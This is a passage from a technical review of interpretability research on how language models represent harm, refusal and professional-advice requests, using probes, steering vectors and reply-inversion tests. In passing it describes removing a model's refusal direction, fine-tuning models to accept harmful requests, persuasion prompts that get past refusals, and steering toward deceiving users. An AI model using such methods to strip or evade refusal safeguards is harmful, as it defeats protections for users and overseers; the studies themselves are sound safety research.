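To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. For some categories, the AUROC at early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so the rewording must have left some other cue in place.

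The researchers also used the altered prompts that Wang and colleagues had made. When the task was to separate harmful prompts from their harmless look-alikes, the untrained model scored close to 0.5, and the score rose fairly steadily over training. This is much better evidence that pretraining teaches a model something about harm. When the researchers used the rephrased harmless prompts instead, scores were again high early in training, presumably because the harmful and harmless prompts again differed in sentence structure.

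Two further controls help to interpret these numbers. In the first, the researchers shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure 20 times. The mean AUROC was 0.51, but individual runs were further from 0.5 at later checkpoints, and some scored high by chance. A single high score for a faint distinction in a fully trained model could therefore also be due to chance. In the second, a direction separating true from false statements about cities did not score near the maximum at initialisation, so the method doesn't always give high scores before training.

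The AUROC curves for the seven categories largely overlapped, and the categories' average activations moved sharply at the same checkpoints, as did the average for harmless prompts. This suggests that training was reorganising the model's activations as a whole. If a probe for professional advice improved during training, a developer would need to check whether probes for unrelated categories had improved just as much before concluding that the model had learned anything about advice.

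The directions still differed from one another. Those for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the direction for harm in general, often along with those for financial crime and drug abuse. Discrimination was further away, hate speech further still, and privacy was the clearest outlier. Some of this pattern was present in the untrained model, so the categories' vocabulary probably accounts for part of it.

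The directions changed most during supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning). The change affected all seven categories and persisted through the later stages. Privacy and hate speech also moved somewhat closer to general harm at this stage. Professional advice might shift in a similar way, but the evidence is thin because none of the seven categories closely resembles it. Even the nearest, financial crime, consists of acts that are illegal whoever gives the advice.

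### Telling one kind of harm from another

A probe trained only on harmful prompts can't tell their categories apart by detecting harm in general. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a probe in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ten categories from the safety dataset Aegis 2.0. They trained a linear readout that scores each prompt for every category on 10,583 harmful prompts and tested it on 982 others. The categories included criminal planning, profanity and self-harm, but not professional advice.

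The readout's average AUROC was 0.937 at layer 22, counting from 0, and 0.497 in a control with shuffled labels. It was already 0.903 at the first layer. If the formula for $d$ applies to these averages, the next 22 layers increased the gap only from about 1.8 to 2.2. Most of the useful information was therefore available before the model had done much processing of the prompt, which suggests that the readout relied mainly on vocabulary. Hate speech had the highest score and harassment the lowest, which fits this explanation, since hate speech probably has more distinctive words.

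Howard and colleagues did include one request labelled "Expert advice" in a separate analysis of when words such as "sorry" become the model's most likely next token. The model refused it, but a single example can't show how the model represents the category.

Unqualified advice might become separable later in the network than these categories, if at all. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), on harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, argues that a model has to organise its activations by task before a linear probe can separate the requests it refuses from those it answers. By analogy, a model may have to represent that a message is about an eviction before it can represent whether the sender wants general information or a decision about their own case.

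### A matched test for professional advice

A good test of a policy boundary would keep the topic and wording constant and vary only the facts that the rule depends on. For unqualified advice, those facts are whether the advice is tailored and whether a professional is involved, which gives four kinds of request. Requests A, B and C cover three of them. The fourth, D, is a general question from a lawyer, such as what the usual deadline for an appeal is. The policy disallows only B.

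All four matter because a probe can succeed on some comparisons for the wrong reason. The table shows the AUROC a probe would get if it perfectly tracked one fact or both.

| What the probe tracks | B against A | B against C | B against D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal topic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tailoring | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Absence of a professional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tailoring and absence of a professional | 1 | 1 | 1 |

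If researchers pooled A, C and D in equal parts into one allowed group, the probe that tracked only tailoring would get a respectable AUROC of 0.83, even though it could not distinguish the tenant from the lawyer at all.

The wording of the prompts needs as much care as the design. In *PolicyPad* (2025), a study of how professionals draft policies for language models, one of the legal experts proposed that a model answer questions about what a user *can* do and refer questions about what they *should* do to a lawyer. This makes pairs easy to write, since changing one word turns a request for options into a request for a decision. But if every disallowed prompt contained "should", a probe could succeed by detecting only that word. Some disallowed prompts would have to omit it, as in "Is it worth appealing?", and some allowed ones would have to include it, as in "When should an appeal reach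 the court?"

Other legal experts in *PolicyPad* wanted the model to ask for the user's jurisdiction or key details of the case before helping. These details would also give a probe an easy cue if they appeared only in tailored requests. In the original example, B comes with court papers and A does not, so a probe could separate them by length. The better version attaches the same papers to all four requests and changes only the question and the description of the sender.

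Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used several of these precautions in a study of general harm in four base models. The training data was XSTest, which pairs safe questions with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person, that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A probe trained partly on double meanings like "kill" might be tested on questions about historical events. Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the text alone for comparison.

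The probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier, and they did better in every group and for every model. Base models therefore seem to encode something about harm that goes beyond individual words and carries over from one kind of question to another. This is stronger evidence than Llorente-Saguer's mean AUROC of 0.982, which came from comparing harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets.

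The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, where the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts, but no more than 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concluded that part of what the probes detect is the appearance of harm. A request for unqualified advice usually looks harmless, so these probes would probably miss it. XSTest does not vary how tailored the requested advice is or the sender's profession.

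The same method would suit the four kinds of advice request with a few changes. All versions of a scenario should go in either the training set or the test set, not both. Researchers should also train the probe on one field, such as law, and test it on another, such as medicine. If it separates B from the other three in both fields, it has found something more general than a difference between two kinds of legal question. A text classifier and, where available, an untrained checkpoint would show how well the wording alone separates the requests.

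The test would need a lot of prompts. Llorente-Saguer found that difference-of-means directions between harmful and harmless prompts stopped improving at about 50 examples of each kind, but a faint distinction is harder to detect. If the model didn't distinguish B from C at all, the AUROC on $n$ independent test prompts of each kind would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/(6n)}$. With 50 of each, that is 0.06, so a true value of 0.53, which corresponds to $d = 0.1$, couldn't be reliably distinguished from chance. It takes about 850 of each for 0.53 to be two standard errors above chance. A few dozen prompts could therefore rule out a strong concept of unqualified advice in a base model, but not a weak one.

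### Information that is missing, present or in use

Even with enough prompts, a probe can miss information that the model has. Tsatsos notes that a linear probe on one layer can miss information the model encodes non-linearly or spreads across layers. Suppose disallowed requests score +1 on some axis in legal prompts and −1 in medical ones, and allowed requests have the opposite scores. A separate probe for each field would classify every request correctly, but a single linear probe that used only this axis would do no better than chance on a balanced mixture. The model would separate allowed from disallowed requests within each field but have no category shared by both, which is close to what the hypothesis about base models predicts.

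Probes can also fail because they were fitted to a different model. Llorente-Saguer found that harm was as easy to detect in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 as in the base version, but along a different direction. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the base version's direction caught 18% of harmful prompts when applied to the instruction-tuned version, while a direction fitted to the instruction-tuned version caught 75%.

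Asking the model directly is a useful check. Wang and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and each was at least 96% accurate on all four datasets, including the two harmful ones where their probes had failed. They concluded that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to extract it. Base models are harder to check this way because they may not follow the instruction. In these experiments, probes on base models generalised about as badly as probes on instruction-tuned models, and slightly less badly in two of three model families.

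A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The clearest example is the untrained OLMo network, whose activations separated harmful from harmless prompts even though the network could not use the difference. In Llorente-Saguer's altered models, developers had removed the direction that makes a model refuse, but the AUROC for harm stayed within 0.003 of the original models' scores. A model's activations can apparently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model answers the harmful ones.

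A probe also doesn't show which direction the model uses, if any. Llorente-Saguer compared two common ways of summarising a prompt. One takes the highest value of each activation across the prompt's tokens, and the other uses only the last token of the formatted message. Both methods detected harm almost perfectly, but their harm directions were 73° apart on average. Removing the last-token direction from the activations hardly affected detection by the first method.

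Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how its behavior changes. The OLMo researchers steered the final instruction-tuned model with directions from six checkpoints and measured how often it refused a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, it refused about 31% of them.

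Directions from the earliest checkpoints had high AUROC on the original test prompts, but they tended to make the output incoherent, and rescaling them did not produce reliable control. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards changed the refusal rate more predictably, and those from after supervised fine-tuning had much stronger effects. Adding the directions could push refusals close to 100%, but subtracting them brought the rate only modestly below 31%. This may be because harm is only one of the things that lead the model to refuse, so raising it is enough to cause a refusal, but lowering it leaves the other causes in place.

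## Whether a category carries its own harm signal

In Maruyama and Pace's OLMo 3 experiments, adding a harm direction to the activations made the model refuse more often. The direction may have changed how the model judged the questions, or it may have made words such as "sorry" more likely regardless of that judgment. A developer who wants a model to refuse request B needs to know which happened, because the rule can apply to the tenant's question even if the question doesn't look harmful.

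### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that chat models encode harmfulness and refusal separately (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025). They compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the whole formatted prompt, which comes after the markers that chat software adds to show that the user has finished. When they removed those markers, a model sometimes stopped refusing the same request, which suggested that the refusal forms while the model processes the markers.

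Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so activations that separate the two groups could encode either harm or refusal. To distinguish these, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful prompts that the model had answered and harmless prompts that it had refused. At the last token of the message, the activations grouped by whether the prompt was harmful. At the last token of the formatted prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers therefore took a harmfulness direction from the end of the message and a refusal direction from the end of the formatted prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means pointing the same way.

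Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two effects apart, Zhao and colleagues designed a reply-inversion test. The prompt states that a user wants to make a cake, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful should therefore answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, rather than "No", which sounds like a refusal. The table shows the examples from their slides.

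| Request in the question | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction changes the answer about the bomb to "No". This direction is unlikely to make a bomb seem safe, so it probably just makes refusal-like words more likely. That weakens the evidence from the cake, where "No" could mean that the judgment stayed the same or that the direction would have produced "No" regardless. The effect of the harmfulness direction is harder to explain this way, since a push towards refusal words wouldn't produce "Certainly".

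The harm and refusal directions are more distinct in some layers than in others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated both directions from 300 harmful AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. Some of this similarity may come from differences in style between the two collections, which would affect both directions. Still, a researcher who looked only at layer 12 could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish harm from refusal.

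Because the two are separate, a model could learn to refuse B and still answer "No" when asked whether B could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite case, in which fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the models' internal judgments of harm. They also used the harmfulness signal to build a detector for unsafe prompts. It was 75% accurate on requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Such a detector would be of little use for professional advice if a request like B produced no harm signal.

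### Removing the harm that categories share

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies with the kind of risk, but Shah and colleagues' CatQA probes all pointed in nearly the same direction. Park and colleagues isolated the part of each category's direction that lies outside the shared harm, which they call the category residual. They tested its effects in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

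They wrote 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of CatQA's 11 categories, 20 for each subcategory. A further set of 100 pairs drew on all the categories about equally. The difference of means at the end of the message gave a harm vector $v_c$ for each category $c$ and a general harm vector $v_g$ for the mixed set. At each layer, they then removed the part of $v_c$ that lay along $v_g$:

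$$r_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g, \qquad \hat{v}_g = \frac{v_g}{\|v_g\|}$$

Here $\|v_g\|$ is the length of the general harm vector, so $\hat{v}_g$ has length one. Suppose a category's vector is (3, 4) and $\hat{v}_g$ is (1, 0). Multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products gives 3, so the part along general harm is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves the residual (0, 4), which is perpendicular to general harm.

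Before steering, Park and colleagues rescaled every residual to length one and multiplied it by a fixed fraction of $\|v_g\|$. Categories with the vectors (3, 0.4) and (3, 4) have residuals of (0, 0.4) and (0, 4), but both residuals become (0, 1) when rescaled to length one. The experiment therefore measures what each residual does at a standard strength, not how much of it a normal prompt contains.

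To test judgment, the researchers used the reply-inversion question with up to 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. They added a residual at the tokens describing the request and counted how many more answers became "Certainly". The first column groups the categories by the size of this increase.

| Increase in judgments of harm | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Largest | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
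| Small | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or near zero | Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

Park and colleagues concluded that some residuals carry harmfulness while others mainly encode the category's subject matter. The two are hard to separate for adult content. The sample pair for that category contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, so the residual could encode sexual explicitness, which a chat model may treat as harmful in itself. Investing is not usually seen as harmful, so adding more of it to a recipe request shouldn't make the request look dangerous to the model.

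The three models ranked the categories similarly. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. For $n$ categories without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of category $i$. If two models agreed exactly on the top six of 11 categories and ordered the other five at random, the squared differences would add up to 20 on average, and $\rho$ would be about 0.91. The high correlations are good evidence that financial advice belongs to the weak group in all three models. They say almost nothing about whether its residual is stronger or weaker than the one for fraud.

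A residual's size is also a poor guide to its effect. The OLMo 3 directions for privacy and hate speech were among the furthest from general harm, so both would leave large residuals. But Park and colleagues found a large effect for hate and only a small one for privacy. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ and the OLMo directions include topic as well as harm. Still, it suggests that a category can be distinctive without having a distinctive harm signal.

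### From a judgment of harm to a refusal

To test refusal, Park and colleagues gave the models the harmless prompts directly and added the residuals throughout the message and the markers after it. The category rankings were less similar across models than they had been for judgments of harm, with correlations of 0.80 for Gemma and Llama, 0.75 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.59 for Llama and Qwen. Adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

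Within each model, residuals that raised judgments of harm usually also raised refusals, with some exceptions. In Qwen, the residual for hate raised "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse just 1.0% of the harmless prompts. The residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 99 prompts, so the difference in refusals would be six prompts. The contrast for hate between 60 changed judgments and one refusal is much clearer, and is consistent with the finding that models encode harm and refusal separately.

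The researchers added each residual at a single layer, where it contained no general harm, and measured how closely the activations in later layers matched the general harm vector. More surprisingly, most residuals increased the match more than random perpendicular directions did. In the two-number example, a later layer might add half of the second number to the first, turning (0, 4) into (2, 4). The residual for hate may therefore make a cake seem harmful partly by increasing general harm in later layers. A category can have its own source of evidence for harm even if the model doesn't judge harm separately for that category.

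### What the financial pairs leave out

The sample pair for financial advice, about the meme stock, varies how reckless the request is but not whether a professional is involved. If the other 99 pairs are similar, the residual contains information about risky investing, and its weak effect provides little evidence about how models represent unqualified advice.

Park and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. A request like B, which models often answer, would usually fail this filter. The financial requests that passed were probably the most alarming, and much of what made them alarming may have been general harm, which the projection then removed. The filter also left out harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Zhao and colleagues needed those cases to distinguish harm from refusal, so Park and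 colleagues' vectors may contain some of each, although they did use the position where harm is easiest to isolate.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of ten phrases, including "I cannot" and "advise against". A model that wrote "I would advise against this" and then drafted a whole investment plan would count as refusing. If the researchers also used these phrases to choose which pairs to keep, the financial set could include requests that the model had answered, but with a warning.

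Harmless general requests are also poorly suited to testing a rule about advice, because the rule depends on a combination of facts, and adding one of them to an unrelated request may change nothing. Suppose a residual encoded tailoring perfectly. Adding it to a request for a cake recipe would give something like a request for a cake that suits the user, which no policy forbids, but adding it to a general question about pensions might produce a question that the policy disallows. A residual could therefore be useful for enforcing the rule even if adding it to a cake request did not make the model refuse.

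Asking about harm can also fail to show that a model represents the policy boundary. Such a model could still label B harmless, since the tenant intends no harm. A question about the rule itself, such as whether a licensed professional should be involved, would let the model use its representation of the boundary.

All three models had also learned to refuse. Llorente-Saguer found that linear directions separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models too, but that doesn't establish whether particular categories have their own harm signals before instruction tuning. Researchers could calculate residuals in a base model from pairs not selected by refusal. For the reply-inversion test, they could compare the probabilities of "Certainly" and "No" as the next word.

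### What refusal depends on

If a category has no harm signal of its own, refusal might still depend on something else in the request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines whether refusal draws on a model's broader information about right and wrong. The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B Instruct and pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly.

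The method copies activations from one request into the model's run on the other, then measures changes along a refusal direction and a moral-judgment direction. To find out which information was responsible, Reblitz-Richardson copied only the part that lay along $k$ directions distinguishing moral from neutral text. The result is a fraction of the full effect:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change after copying } k \text{ directions}}{\text{change after copying everything}}$$

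| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding moral information beyond the third direction kept increasing the effect on judgment but not on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as the larger sets. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that OLMo's refusals depend on harm and not on moral content more broadly. But two-thirds of the effect on refusal remains unexplained, and with 42 pairs the difference between refusal and judgment is uncertain. The 95% interval for a closely related comparison runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs.

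Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying moral information had almost the same effect on refusal as on judgment (0.85 and 0.79), while the harm direction alone reached only 0.59. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, but 19 pairs were too few to classify it. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the only evidence that refusal depends on harm is a correlation between directions. This variety fits Park and colleagues' finding that largely the same residuals seem harmful across models, but their effect on refusal differs.

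Reblitz-Richardson also ran a version of the reply-inversion test. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5 14B and 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result did not replicate in a rerun that compared the harm direction with random directions of equal strength. In that rerun, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues used earlier Llama models, so the failed replication doesn't refute their result, but it is a good reason to ask for random controls.

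Park and colleagues describe random controls only for their measurements of general harm in later layers. Their weak categories partly make up for this. The residuals for fraud and financial advice hardly changed the answers, even though they were the same length as those for hate and adult content. The disturbance from adding a vector of that length therefore can't by itself explain the large effects of the other two.

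Instruction tuning seems to have created most of OLMo's refusal direction rather than just connecting concepts the base model already had. Reblitz-Richardson calculated a direction in the base model from harmful and harmless requests and compared it with the refusal direction in the instruction-tuned model. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice the 0.070 threshold for the top 5% of comparable random directions. The paper contrasts this with 0.999 for moral directions, but that figure measures their stability at the end of pretraining. A fairer comparison is the moral directions' similarity before and after supervised fine-tuning, which was 0.757. Even by that comparison, the refusal direction changed far more.

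None of these requests tested unqualified advice. One example series in the paper goes from help setting a monthly budget to help laundering money, so the user's intent gets worse while the subject remains money. A refusal mechanism that depended on harm or on broad moral content would be unlikely to activate for the tenant in request B.

### A topic without a harm signal

A category with a weak residual can still carry a harm signal. Fraud and financial advice are both in the weak group, yet the models that Yeo and colleagues studied reliably refused fraud. A general harm signal may be enough to make a model refuse fraud, with the residual adding only details about the kind of crime. The retained financial prompts could work the same way, because the models had refused them too.

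An ordinary request for professional advice may also produce only a weak general harm signal. The model could represent the topic in detail, and perhaps the user's wish for a tailored answer, without representing the request as harmful. There would then be little harm signal to strengthen, but training could succeed by connecting refusal to tailoring and the absence of a professional, if the model already represents both. If it doesn't represent who is asking, training would have to create that distinction to keep the model from refusing the lawyer in request C.

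Park and colleagues' method could help tell these cases apart if researchers built the vectors from requests like B and their allowed counterparts, without selecting requests by whether the model refused them. They could add the resulting residual to a general question about pensions, then ask the model whether the question could cause harm and whether a licensed professional should be involved. If only the second answer changed, the residual would carry information about the policy without making the question seem harmful.

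## Does weak separation predict failed steering?

Suppose researchers add a direction for unqualified advice to a model's activations as it answers a general question about pensions, and the answer doesn't change. The model might lack the concept, but steering also fails for other reasons. Researchers disagree about whether they can predict these failures from how well the activations separate for the two groups of examples used to find the direction. If they can, a developer could check the separation for professional advice before trying to steer with it.

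### Steering strength and steerability

Steering replaces the activation $a$ at a chosen layer with

$$a' = a + \lambda s$$

where $s$ is the direction and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. If $s$ is a difference of means, a strength of 1 moves the average negative example to where the average positive example was. A negative strength pushes activations the other way.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured steering with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other doesn't. In a dataset about impatience, for example, a question might offer $10 now or $100 in a week. They computed $s$ from the model's activations with each answer filled in. To measure the behaviour, they compared the logits of the two answers, which are the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting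 them to probabilities:

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

Here $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour. When $m$ is 0, both answers are equally likely. When $m$ is 2, the model is about 7.4 times as likely to give $y_+$ as the other answer.

Tan and colleagues averaged $m$ over the test questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the averages, and called its slope the steerability. If the average is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2 at 1, the steerability is 1.5. A model that always takes the $10 has a high $m$ without any steering, but its steerability is zero if adding the direction leaves $m$ unchanged.

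Steering can raise the average $m$ while lowering it on many questions. If it raises $m$ by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average still rises by 1. Tan and colleagues call the questions that move the wrong way anti-steerable, and for several behaviours these made up almost half the total. This was partly due to the answer format. Steering worked better for some behaviours when the target answer was B and for others when it was A, although the researchers had balanced the two when computing the direction. Like a probe that relies on particular words, a steering direction can depend on features unrelated to the intended behaviour.

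### Overlap along the steering line

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 of these datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. For each dataset, Braun computed a steering direction at layer 13 from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

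Braun then measured how far each activation lay along the line through the two group averages. The separation between the groups is

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}_+ - \text{mean}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}_+ + \text{var}_-)}}$$

$d'$ is the gap $d$ from the signal detection model, measured along the steering direction. For the most steerable behaviours, the two groups formed tight clusters that didn't overlap. For the least steerable, they overlapped heavily. Across the 36 datasets, those with a higher $d'$ tended to have higher steerability, larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. All three rank correlations were statistically significant.

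The correlation with anti-steerable questions is the most informative, because whether steering moves a question the right way depends much less on the length of $s$ than the size of the effect does. Braun didn't rescale the directions, so a behaviour with a larger difference of means got a larger push at the same strength. Doubling the length of $s$ would roughly double the slope even if the direction were no more accurate.

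A direction can also be poor because it averages differences that point in different directions. Suppose disallowed and allowed requests differ by (4, 0) in law and by (0, 4) in medicine. The average difference is (2, 2), which is 45° away from both and has a length of 2.8 instead of 4. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the differences for individual pairs were about twice as long as the average difference, while in the least steerable they were more than four times as long, so more of each difference cancelled out.

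Changing the prompts didn't make steering reliable. Braun tried seven ways of eliciting each behaviour, some with added instructions or example answers. The resulting directions had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but every version left 29% to 43% of questions anti-steerable, and the same datasets tended to be difficult each time. Braun concluded that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but all seven versions used the same questions, so badly chosen questions could have hurt steering in all of them.

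Braun also found that linear classifiers could separate the groups even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is little evidence that the model encodes these behaviours clearly along some other direction, because Braun evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them. With 4,096 weights, the classifiers could have fitted almost any labels.

### Signal and noise in six models

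Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several measures of separation on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 concern personas, five truthfulness and seven safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

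Here $\mu$ is the difference of means, and $\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+)$ and $\text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)$ are the total variances of the positive and negative groups. A group's total variance is the sum of its variances along each activation dimension.

Consider two invented categories, fraud and unqualified advice, in a model whose activations have only two numbers. Each number has a variance of 1 in every group, so each group's total variance is 2. The difference of means has length 4 for fraud and 1 for unqualified advice:

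$$\text{SNR}_{\text{fraud}} = \frac{4^2}{2+2} = 4, \qquad \text{SNR}_{\text{advice}} = \frac{1^2}{2+2} = 0.25$$

Fraud has four times the mean difference of advice and 16 times the SNR. In this example $d'$ is also 4 for fraud and 1 for advice, which corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.998 and 0.76 if the scores are normally distributed. Most pairs of one allowed and one disallowed request for advice would still be ranked correctly, but the two groups' scores would overlap considerably.

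Bhattarai and Alhanai calculated the SNR and steerability for every combination of dataset and layer. The correlation between the two was 0.76 across the six models, and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. It was still 0.74 when they controlled for differences between layers or between datasets.

These are correlations, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that some third factor could produce both good separation and successful steering. The length of the direction is one candidate, since a longer direction increases both the SNR and the size of the change that steering makes to the activations. In the persona datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the four Qwen and Gemma models. Rescaling all the directions to the same length would show how much of the relationship remains.

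These datasets also don't directly test how a model handles requests for professional advice. The persona questions test whether the model would endorse a statement, such as one about treating others with kindness. The safety questions on health and personal finances are closer, but they test whether the model picks the safe answer, not whether it recognises that a request needs a licensed professional. Braun's model was instruction-tuned too, so neither study shows that separation predicts steerability in base models.

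### When the recovered direction misses

To investigate why separation might matter, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction $v_0$:

$$x = \alpha v_0 + \sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

The amount $\alpha$ of the true direction was slightly higher on average in the positive group. The other directions $v_i$ were noise, with 20 to 120 of them active in each example. The researchers took 400 examples from each group, calculated the difference between the two groups' means, and measured its cosine similarity with $v_0$.

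Across 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between the SNR and this similarity was 0.91. The SNR correlated much more weakly with the number of active noise directions (−0.33) and hardly at all with how closely the directions resembled one another (−0.01). This suggests that when separation is low, the recovered direction differs from the true one, so steering pushes the model towards something else.

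Some of this follows from how averages work. Let $\delta$ be the length of the true difference, $T$ the sum of the two total variances and $n$ the number of independent examples per group. In a space with many dimensions, the similarity between the recovered and true directions is roughly

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + T/n}}$$

If $\delta$ is 1 and $T$ is 400, then 400 examples per group give a similarity of about 0.71, and 4,000 give about 0.95. A developer could then make up for weak separation by collecting more examples.

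A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain most of Braun's failures, though. For most datasets, a direction computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction from all 500. The 150 pairs were among the 500, but if the differences had been pure noise, that overlap alone would have produced a similarity of only about 0.55. Adding more pairs therefore barely changed most of the directions, yet many still steered badly.

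The artificial test can't explain those cases because it assumes a single true direction exists. It is good evidence that weak separation can lead to a poor estimate of a direction, but not that weak separation means the model lacks the concept.

### Fifty behaviours and no relationship

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found no relationship between separation and steering quality. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including talking like a pirate, being agreeable, deceiving the user and impersonating Marie Curie. The model wrote free text, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour. The correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045, so separation accounted for only 0.2% of the variation. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference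 from a correlation of 0.76.

Bas and Novak measured the difference between the group averages but not the spread within each group. Suppose a third invented category has a mean difference of 4, like fraud, but a variance of 16 for each of its two numbers. Its SNR is 16 / (32 + 32) = 0.25, the same as for unqualified advice. But it would score the same as fraud on Bas and Novak's measure.

Bhattarai and Alhanai's results for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, partly support this explanation. In the persona datasets, the squared mean difference alone had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability, compared with 0.70 for the full SNR. But its rank correlation was 0.49, whereas Bas and Novak's was −0.12, so ignoring spread probably isn't the whole explanation. Bhattarai and Alhanai also pooled many layers, across which activations can differ greatly in size, while Bas and Novak used only layer 15.

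Bas and Novak may not have measured separation in the activations. They describe their measure in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. If they used trait scores, their result is not evidence about whether separation in the activations predicts how well steering works.

The studies also measure different outcomes. An average trait score doesn't measure how much steering changes a behaviour, as a slope does, so an already agreeable model can score highly for agreeableness without steering. Tan and colleagues stopped at a strength of 1.5, whereas Bas and Novak tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores rose at first and then fell, while the text became less coherent and less relevant. If they didn't rescale the directions, behaviours with larger mean differences would have started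 to decline at lower strengths, and better separation could have lowered their average scores. A multiple-choice test wouldn't detect this breakdown because it compares only two possible next tokens.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It covers 1.4 million responses from three small models, generated for 150 concepts at a wide range of strengths. A judge model labelled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered. Success rates rose and then fell as strength increased, and averaged only 11% to 23% depending on the model and method. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts, so an average over fixed strengths depends partly on how many of those strengths fall within each concept's working range.

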